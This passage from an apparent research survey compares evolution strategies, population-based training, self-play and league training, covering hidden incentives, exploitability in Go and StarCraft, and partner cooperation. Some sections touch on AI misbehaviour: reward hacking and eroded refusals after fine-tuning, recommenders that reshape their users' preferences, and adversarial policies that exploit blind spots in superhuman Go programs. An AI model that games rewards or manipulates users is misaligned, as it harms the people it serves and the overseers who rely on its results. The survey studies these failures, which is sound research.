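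Gradient training can also preserve more variety if developers change its objective. Hayes and colleagues cite Vector Policy Optimization, which trains a model to produce sets of different good answers and improves Pass@K, though it lowers Pass@1. Combining ES and GRPO gives mixed results. Ba and colleagues split the training budget, running ES first and GRPO second. With this approach, R1-Distill-1.5B reached an average Pass@32 of 79.2%, the highest of any method, and kept most of the Pass@1 gain from GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.5%, below both the untrained model's 78.6% and the 80.4% from ES alone.

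### Confident and uncertain mistakes

Hayes and colleagues also measured how varied the models' wrong answers were. They took the problems that each trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had lost and computed the entropy of its final answers across repeated samples. For more than a quarter of the problems lost under gradient training, the entropy was close to zero, meaning that the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied.

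This difference affects how easily a user can detect errors. If a model gives five different answers to the same question, the user has a reason to distrust all of them, whereas five identical wrong answers look reliable.

Variety could also make voting more useful. In a vote, the model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer wins, so no one needs to know the right answer. Hayes and colleagues found that ES overtook gradient training on voting accuracy as the number of answers grew. Ba and colleagues found smaller and less consistent differences after GSM8K training. With 32 votes, ES led by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and GRPO led by 0.6 on Llama-3.2-3B. Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and a model can have broad coverage without meeting that condition.

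### Safety training

Based on the answer-length experiment, Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original model, because ES is less prone to reward hacking. But the evidence on drift suggests that ES with a small population could accidentally make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, just as it weakened factual knowledge in Hoy and colleagues' experiment. Such damage isn't inevitable, since IFEval scores improved in the same experiment, but IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format or length, which is quite different from refusing a harmful request.

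None of these six studies tested refusals, deception or power-seeking. The models had at most 8 billion weights, except for Hayes and colleagues' models, which had 14 and 32 billion. The training tasks were mainly separate questions with answers that a program could check, so a model had little to gain from misleading an overseer or acquiring resources. A safety test on these models could detect accidental damage from drift. To find out whether selection favors deception more than gradients do, researchers would need to train models both ways on a task that rewards deception.

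## Experiments that add population-based training to an ordinary learner

Population-based training (PBT) adds copying to an ordinary gradient learner, so researchers can run the same learner with and without selection. They call the gradient learner the inner loop and the copying step the outer loop. The two loops can respond to different consequences of the same behavior, even when both use the same reward.

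### A learner that should ignore the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a content recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting, or because its recommendations change who uses the service and what they like, which makes clicks easier to predict. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. But the developers of a news service probably don't want their recommender to become more accurate by driving away unpredictable readers.

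One precaution is to make the learner myopic by training it only on immediate reward. Changing its users would still improve its later results, but that incentive should stay hidden, meaning the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

To test whether it does stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

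| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A truly myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure in this test. It means the agent gives up immediate reward in a way that improves its own later situation.

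The inner loop was REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so its updates used only the current reward. PBT tuned the step size and scored each learner on its reward in the last step of every interval. If a learner cooperates with probability p, the two loops pull p in opposite directions:

1. At any given step, cooperating costs 0.5 whatever the agent did before, so the inner loop lowers p on average.
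2. When PBT scores the learner, its previous action adds p to the expected reward, its current action subtracts p/2, and the constant is −1/2. The expected score is therefore (p − 1)/2.
3. This score rises with p. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45.
4. PBT's copying therefore spreads high values of p.
5. The inner loop starts lowering p again until the next round of copying.

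The learners almost never failed the test without population-based training (PBT), but they often failed it with PBT when the population was large and the interval short. A population of 1,000 learners is more likely than one of 10 to include an exceptional cooperator, and a short interval gives PBT more chances to copy it.

PBT produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every step, so a longer scoring period can't fully explain the cooperation. The other reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier. Suppose five learners all cooperate, earning 0 each, until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and PBT replaces a second learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5. One step later both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT starts to replace the defectors.

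A second test used supervised learning. A model had to predict two random numbers with a mean of 0, so its best guess for each was 0. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it lowers the total error over the two steps if the first number's variance is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, but PBT with large populations often failed it.

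Like PBT's copying, a gradient-based outer loop can undo the inner loop's myopia if it optimizes over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1.

Q-learning, a gradient-free method, failed even without an outer loop. The learner kept a running average of the reward for each action and ignored future reward, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Whenever it switched to defecting, it soon earned −0.5 for defecting twice in a row, which brought the average for defecting back down. Krueger and colleagues had started the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad defection. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

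### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that arrives next. Because PBT makes the two compete to be copied, cooperating helps a rival. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to the same environment before PBT ranks them.

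In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of learners without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 ranked after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation. At each step, a user of one of ten types arrives, and a small neural network chooses which of ten types of article to put at the top. The user then clicks on an article, and the network learns to predict these clicks. Showing an article increases that user type's interest in similar ones. Users interested in the top article also become more likely to return, so their share of the audience grows.

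Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own users. They did this 20 times with population-based training (PBT) and 20 times without it. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the weights of the less accurate recommenders with those of the more accurate ones. It didn't change any training settings, so any difference came from the copying alone.

With PBT, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they started. An accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused more shift than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

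The simulation has both side effects built in, so we can't use it to estimate how much real recommenders change their users. The result also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of user types and on the audience changing faster than individual users' interests.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. The 20 audiences start out identical but soon diverge, so the best recommendations for one may be poor for another. Context swapping needs environments that stay similar, and real groups of users may not stay similar.

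In each of these experiments, the designer had limited what the learner's updates respond to, but not what determines its score. A discount factor of 0 removes future reward from the gradient, but past actions still affect the reward that PBT measures. PBT therefore selects on outcomes that the learner's updates were designed to exclude. Developers who count on a learner being myopic would also have to check what the tuning method selects for.

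### Selection that favors quick gains

Population-based training (PBT) optimizes over a longer horizon than a learner that accounts for only one step, but a shorter one than the whole training run. It ranks members on their current performance, so it can discard one that would have performed best by the end of training.

A high learning rate, or step size, lets a network's weights move over a wide area, so good hand-designed schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Cutting it usually improves performance at once because the weights settle. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021), PBT set the rate for 50 image classifiers and cut it early. Networks trained on the schedules PBT found reached 71.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, compared with 76.6% for a hand-designed schedule.

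FIRE PBT, an alternative to ordinary population-based training, divides the population into groups, only one of which competes on current accuracy. To judge a member of another group, a separate worker copies its weights, trains them with the settings of a group selected more for immediate accuracy, and records how quickly accuracy improves. If two networks reach the same accuracy, the algorithm favors the one improving faster, on the assumption that it will finish higher. Networks trained with FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy.

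In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in reinforcement learning. They trained populations of 32 PPO agents on five simulated robots. PBT ranked the agents every million steps. Random search started with the same range of settings but never copied anything. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

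| Robot | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 |

PBT was level or ahead on most robots early on, but after a billion steps it trailed on four of the five. On Walker2D it finished below a single PPO agent with default settings, which scored 4,261.

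Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Selection keeps favoring lower learning rates and less exploration, as it did with the image classifiers, and repeated copying leaves a population of closely related agents that all search the same area. To separate these causes, they fixed every agent at the default settings, so that PBT could only copy weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying alone did better than 32 independent runs because it spread the weights from lucky runs. PBT did worse on both robots when it could also change the settings, which points to the first cause. In other cases, copying alone did worse than independent runs, which points to the second.

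Short-sighted selection can affect an agent's behavior as well as its score. The humanoid can earn a good reward by running on one leg, and an agent that moves away from that gait loses a lot of reward at first. If it ranks poorly as a result, PBT may overwrite it before it finds a better gait. One PBT run on the humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps.

PBT did better when it ranked its members less often. Most populations that ranked every 10, 25 or 50 million steps finished ahead of random search, though the best interval varied by robot, so copying itself is not the main problem. Doulazmi and colleagues' method runs four groups with different intervals and lets agents move between them. A slower group can take weights from a faster one but not its settings, because those may suit only quick gains. After a billion steps, this method had the highest reward on all five robots,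 including 23,793 on the humanoid. Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare it with FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation.

Jaderberg and colleagues warned in 2017 that PBT is greedy and can get stuck with ten or fewer members. Nisioti and colleagues' comparison of weight-noise tolerance used eight members, so its results may not generalize to larger PBT populations.

### Rewards evolved in Capture the Flag

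Designers can also give the two loops different objectives on purpose. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this with Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. One win or loss after thousands of actions gives a learner very little information to learn from, and agents trained by self-play on match results alone learned nothing.

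Each of the 30 agents in the population therefore had its own internal reward, a set of weights for 13 game events such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The weights began at random sizes, positive for helpful events and negative for harmful ones. Gradient training maximized this internal reward, while PBT selected for winning:

1. Agents played with and against others of similar skill, and the algorithm updated their skill ratings from the results.
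2. It periodically paired an agent with another and used the ratings to estimate how a team made up of one would do against a team made up of the other.
3. An agent that did badly in this comparison took over the other's network, internal reward and training settings.
4. Each copied reward weight or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent played 1,000 games before its weights and settings could change again.

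A reward for picking up flags could spread only if agents that learned from it won matches. Researchers have used similar two-level schemes to evolve rewards that make agents help one another.

The evolved rewards changed during training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Agents also defended their own base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) attribute the decline to agents learning to divide the work between them.

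To find out what each part of the method contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues removed parts of it and tested the resulting agents on a version of the game without opponents, which none of them had trained on. Pairs trained by self-play with Quake's standard points as the reward scored an average of 9 flags per match. Adding PBT raised the average to 14, and also evolving the rewards raised it to 23. The full agent, which also had a memory system working at two speeds, averaged 37.

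The rise from 9 to 14 can't be attributed to selection alone, because PBT also gave the agents a variety of teammates and opponents. The rise from 14 to 23 is better evidence that evolving the rewards helped, since both groups used PBT and the same type of network. But Quake's standard points leave out seven of the 13 events, including a teammate picking up a flag, whereas the internal rewards covered all 13 from the start, so some of the gain may come from a fuller list of rewards and penalties. A run that kept the initial random reward weights fixed would show how much evolution added.

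## Competitive games: are agents from populations and leagues harder to exploit?

In Capture the Flag, population-based training both selected among agents and gave them a variety of opponents. Variety could help in any competitive game, because an agent can beat every opponent it trained against and still lose to a new one. Researchers measure this weakness as exploitability.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

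Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest non-transitive game, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. If an agent that always plays rock repeatedly trains to beat a copy of itself, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version loses every round to some opponent, even though it beats the version before it and so looks like progress. The only unexploitable policy is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability.

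Learners that mix their moves can circle too. Suppose a learner plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, then against a copy of this learner paper earns 0.1 per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1. Self-play makes paper more common until scissors becomes the better reply, then rock, and the cycle repeats. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three probabilities (here 0.036) never changes, so the learner orbits the safe policy of playing each move a third of the time, whose product is 0.037, without getting closer. Real training takes steps of finite size, which tend to push the learner away from the safe policy.

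Copying winners doesn't stop the cycling, because the replicator equation also describes selection. In a population with 40% rock players, paper players earn the most and leave the most copies, and then scissors players do. A small population can fare even worse, because if it loses its scissors players by chance, paper takes over completely.

Keeping old opponents in training helps. In fictitious play, each new policy is the best reply to the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that has so far played only rock and paper switches to scissors once it has played paper more than twice as often as rock. Its moves keep rotating, but their average approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors. PSRO works similarly, but replies to an equilibrium mixture of past policies instead of their plain average.

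Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out two drawbacks: each reply requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the guarantee covers only the mixture of policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the newest policy is still a single move that anyone can beat, so a developer who deploys only the latest agent loses the guarantee.

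### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also leave weaknesses in a game like Go, where both players see the whole board. If two copies of a program overlook the same danger, neither exploits the other's mistake, so training doesn't correct it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exploitable weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. The same strategy works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can use it without a computer's help.

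Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The researchers varied how many positions the program examines before each move. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 positions, and the results below are for 65,536.

KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions featuring the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but a new adversary that used a larger ring won 56% of its games. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

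The second defense partly protected KataGo. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the latest one still won 42% of its games, although it was trained with only about a quarter as much computation as KataGo. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

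The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games against a ring attack. That rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the weakness and leaves self-play as a likely explanation.

The second defense is the closest of the three to training with a population, but its adversaries had little variety. Each one started from the previous one's weights, and all nine used some version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so a large enough collection of different attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But collecting those attacks would take much more computation, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. The researchers suggest that PSRO might discover the ring attack automatically and train the program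 to resist it, but they did not test this.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found similar gaps in Connect Four and Chomp, much smaller games in which a computer can work out perfect play. Agents trained like KataGo got strong results but persistently missed the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Adding training signals from the perfect solutions substantially reduced these errors, so variety among opponents isn't the only remedy. However, this approach isn't available for Go because nobody has a perfect solution to train on.

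### Training against 20 to 80 opponents

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) directly tested whether training against more opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. In the paper, "population based training" means training one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that have the same network design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. The opponents learn while the protagonist is frozen, then the protagonist learns against all of them while they are frozen, and the cycle repeats. The method doesn't copy strong agents or discard weak ones.

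Every agent trains with PPO for the same number of steps, so a run with n opponents takes n + 1 times as much compute as self-play. Czempin and Gleave trained five victims in each setting for 25 million steps and froze them. They then trained three attackers against each victim for up to 50 million steps. The attackers could play against the victim but could not inspect its weights.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Each player sees only part of the grid. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore victims trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave then trained protagonists against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more steps against protagonists trained with more opponents, although the results were noisy and each increase helped less than the one before. With 80 opponents,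 attackers needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play victims, but training the protagonist took 81 times as much compute.

When the attackers trained for longer, the ranking changed and self-play victims looked more robust. Attackers trained against the protagonists eventually outscored them on average, whereas attackers trained against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play victim is unstable. If so, self-play victims may be less robust than they look.

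Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player, the defender, knows which is the target. The other player, the aggressor, scores by being close to the target while the defender is far from it, so it has to watch the defender for clues. Attackers found no weakness in the original game. Czempin and Gleave therefore let the players send each other any of 50 symbols that have no effect on play. The best policy is to ignore the symbols, but self-play aggressors had not learned to do so reliably. After 25 million steps, attackers playing the defender scored almost twice as much as an ordinary self-play defender.

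Training against several opponents largely fixed this. Attackers had to train for at least 25 million steps, as long as the victim had, to do better than its training opponents, and even after 50 million steps their advantage was small. Victims trained against two opponents were about as robust as those trained against 16, so tripling the training compute was enough to get the whole benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many more variations.

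Selection can't explain these gains, because the method didn't use any, but the extra computation might explain some of them. With the computation needed to train a protagonist and 80 opponents, a developer could instead train 81 agents by self-play, then use some more computation to attack each one and keep the agent that holds out longest. Some self-play agents in Laser Tag were hard to exploit, so this might work about as well. Czempin and Gleave argue that extra self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has stopped improving, but that argument doesn't count against choosing among separate runs.

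### Leagues: high ratings and high exploitability

AlphaStar's designers built more variety into its opponents. Its league had 12 learning agents, nine of them exploiters, and produced almost 900 different players in 44 days. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. It earned its Grandmaster rating in online games against people, so the rating doesn't measure how well it would do against opponents trained only to beat it.

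The league's own exploiters can miss weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 follow-up, trained exploiters to pursue particular goals. These exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole.

Han and colleagues at Tencent found that a small copy of AlphaStar's league produced only a narrow range of strategies, so they added more varied exploiters. After 57 days of training, the resulting agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. But they had also built rules about the game into the main agent's training and changed its learning algorithm, so the added variety may not fully explain the result.

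Zihan Ding, with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin, trained agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter II with five methods and measured both their ratings and their exploitability. They first published the work in 2024, and Ding also reports it in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026). All five methods were built on PPO with the same settings, and two used no population. In independent PPO, two learners play each other, and in the two-timescale version they learn at different speeds.

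To rate the agents, they used Elo, a system best known from chess. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

They then froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new PPO exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. An agent's exploitability is the exploiter's final win rate against it. The table gives separate results for agents that play on the left and right of the screen.

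| Method | Training steps | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploitability (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | about 50 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale PPO | about 50 million | 1,080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | about 250 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | about 250 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League | about 700 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

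League training and PSRO produced the highest ratings. On the left side, the best league agent was rated 600 points above independent PPO, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 97%. Yet a new exploiter beat the league agents in 94% of games, about as often as it beat the independent PPO agents. League training and independent PPO differed from PSRO in exploitability by about as much as results varied between runs.

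Agents trained only against the game's built-in opponent had an exploitability of 0.99 on both sides of the screen, higher than that of almost all the other agents in the table. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by crouching in defense and kicking low at the right moments.

Elo can't measure this weakness because it gives each player a single number based on results against the current pool. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains six players who always choose rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. The paper player wins most of its games and gets the highest rating, although the scissors player beats it every time. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player gets a lower rating because it only breaks even on average.

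A league agent can have the same problem on a larger scale. At one stage of the Street Fighter training, a main exploiter beat every earlier saved version of the main agent with high probability, but the current main agent had learned to beat this exploiter. The league corrected the weaknesses its own exploiters found, but there were others that a new exploiter could find.

Zihan Ding trained every exploiter until it stopped improving, so the win rates don't show how long each one needed. If league agents took much longer to beat, as the Laser Tag protagonists did, they would be safer against an attacker with limited training time. Independent PPO may also have been rated too low, because every method used the same PPO settings, which may not be the best for self-play.

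### Games in which exploitability can be computed exactly

A trained exploiter can fail because it is weak, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues avoided this problem by writing software that computes the perfect opponent in five games. One is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. If J is the average payoff to player 1, and π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies for the two seats, its exploitability is

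½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

The maximum is the most a perfect opponent can win as player 1, and the minimum, with its sign reversed, is the most it can win as player 2. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays at random has 0.

Rudolph and colleagues compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO, with four more specialized methods, including PSRO and a version of fictitious play called NFSP. For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs per combination. They then ran the five best combinations ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

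The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three of the five games. In one version of Hex, some PSRO runs found an unexploitable policy, but others with the same settings did not. Direct matches between the trained agents produced a similar ranking.

This result seems to contradict the argument that self-play goes round in circles. The explanation is that these methods also reward an agent for keeping its choices random. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three policy-gradient methods, makes this explicit. At each update, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

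E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's action, A. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy ρ, such as uniformly random play, and α sets its strength. The third penalizes large changes from the current policy, πₜ, with η as the step size. PPO's bonus for randomness and its limit on the size of each update have much the same effects as these two penalties.

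In rock-paper-scissors, the second term, the penalty, turns the circle into an inward spiral that ends at the safe policy. In most games the safe policy isn't uniformly random, so a strong penalty pulls the agent away from that policy, and a weak penalty may not stop the cycling. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method in self-play can reach an equilibrium of a game with such a penalty added to it. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training gets close to the equilibrium, though the last one may not.

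Rudolph and colleagues caution that they haven't proved policy gradients are better in general. They tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants, and in early experiments all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. The limit on training time may have hurt PSRO most, since it trains a new policy for every reply, from scratch or nearly so. Four of the five games use a board with only nine cells. A penalty for predictable play can stop an agent from cycling among moves it already tries, but it may not lead the agent to discover a long, unusual plan like the ring attack in Go.

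### Exploiting weak opponents without becoming exploitable

An unexploitable agent may win little from weak opponents, so it isn't always the most useful one. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, always playing rock against this player earns an average of 0.4 points per round, while the unexploitable strategy of playing at random earns nothing. An agent that replaces a tenth of its random moves with rock earns 0.04 points per round from this player, but an opponent that always plays paper can now win 0.1 points per round from the agent.

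Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured both qualities in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played 1,000-round matches against 43 programs, mostly entries from competitions held around 2000. Some are deliberately weak, and others try to predict the opponent's next move from its past ones. Lanctot and colleagues recorded each agent's average winnings across all 43 programs and its largest average loss to any one of them.

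| Agent | Average winnings per match | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs and another learner | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first competition | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights | 201 | 46 |
| IMPALA, trained against another IMPALA learner | 16 | 9 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |

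The loss of 9 for random play is mostly luck, because even among opponents of equal strength, one will come out ahead.

When trained against another learner of its own kind, IMPALA, a policy-gradient method, learned to play safely but not to exploit weak opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it against the 43 programs instead, its winnings rose to about 220. When they trained it against only 33 of the programs and tested it against the other ten, it won between 120 and 130. So some of its skill transferred to unfamiliar opponents, but much of it was specific to the opponents it had trained against.

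PopRL is IMPALA trained with a mix of opponents, playing each training match against either one of the 43 programs or another PopRL learner. It earns reward by exploiting the programs' weaknesses and loses reward when it becomes predictable to the other learner. It is also trained to identify its opponent, which improved IMPALA's results against unfamiliar programs. PopRL won slightly more than Iocaine Powder but was also slightly more exploitable.

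PopRL may be easier to exploit than it appears, because Lanctot and colleagues measured its exploitability with the same 43 programs it trained against. When they trained new exploiters against each of those programs, the programs' average loss rose from 316 to 420. A new exploiter might also win more than 11 from PopRL. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason for computing a perfect opponent where possible: scores against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but are vulnerable themselves.

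The trade-off was clearest in a set of simpler learners that adjust their moves according to how well each move would have done so far. Responding to more patterns gave these learners more ways to exploit others but also made them easier to mislead. A learner that ignored recent moves when choosing the next one won 60 on average and lost at most 26. One that kept separate records for each possible previous round won 170 on average and lost up to 64. One that separated its records by the last two rounds won only slightly more, 174, but lost up to 122.

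An agent that recognizes its opponent can reduce the trade-off by playing safely until it detects a weakness. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained such an agent for two small poker games, using PPO and league self-play. The agent reads the history of earlier hands to learn how its opponent plays. It won significantly more from flawed hand-written opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium result is limited evidence of safety, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to punish an opponent's mistakes.

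### Opponent diversity or selection?

The best evidence that a population makes agents harder to exploit comes from Laser Tag and Simple Push, where only the number of opponents and the extra computation could have helped. The evidence that selection helps is much weaker. Copying winners can't stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and repeated copying can reduce variety by filling a population with closely related agents.

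Selecting which opponents to train against might still help. Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, while PSRO gives more weight to those in the equilibrium mixture. In Street Fighter, PSRO had higher ratings and slightly lower exploitability than fictitious self-play. But in the games Rudolph and colleagues tested, a version of fictitious play generally did better than PSRO. These methods also differ in how they train each policy, so neither result isolates the effect of the weighting.

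AlphaStar's league doesn't isolate the effect of population selection, because its designers created much of the league's variety themselves, for example by giving exploiters different targets and periodically resetting them. Han and colleagues did let some exploiters inherit weights from successful predecessors, but they introduced this along with exploiters that started from different human strategies.

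Czempin and Gleave's setup would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one group of protagonists against 20 independent opponents, and another against 20 opponents whose weakest members are regularly overwritten with copies of the strongest. Training each group would take about the same amount of compute. If new attackers took longer to beat the second group, selection would have made the protagonists harder to exploit than variety alone did. If they took less time, the copying probably removed opponents that the protagonists still needed to train against.

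## Cooperation with partners in populations of learning agents

An agent that no opponent can exploit may still be a poor partner. Two players that share the same reward only have to adapt to what the other does. If their interests conflict, each also needs a reason not to leave the work to the other, because it could gain by doing so.

### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

In a competitive game, players keep changing their strategies to exploit each other's weaknesses. A shared reward removes this pressure, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Once two partners have found a way of working together, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so self-play stops producing new experience.

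Suppose two robots have to pass each other in a corridor, and each keeps either left or right. A robot trained by self-play learns to keep to one side, chosen by chance. It then passes its own copies every time, but collides with robots from separate training runs about half the time.

Copying the most successful robots doesn't help. If 60% of a population keeps right and robots meet at random, right-keepers pass safely 60% of the time and left-keepers 40%. If each type leaves copies in proportion to its success, the share of right-keepers rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8% over four rounds. The robots then have near-perfect scores but almost no left-keepers to practice with.

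Researchers usually study this problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game as a test. Agents trained by self-play or population-based training played very well with each other but far worse with a program trained to imitate people.

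### Partners with different habits and skills

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, compared four ways of training a partner. They kept the learning algorithm and the network the same and varied only whom the agent trained with:

- In self-play, the agent trains with itself.
- In population play, 32 agents learn together in random pairs, and nothing copies the better ones.
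- In behavioral cloning play, the agent trains with a program that imitates recorded human games.
- In fictitious co-play, the agent trains with a pool of 96 frozen partners. These are 32 separately trained self-play agents, each saved before training, at half its final reward and at the end.

In population play, the agents adapt to one another and tend to end up playing the same way. If a new agent instead trains with frozen partners, which no longer learn, it has to adapt to them.

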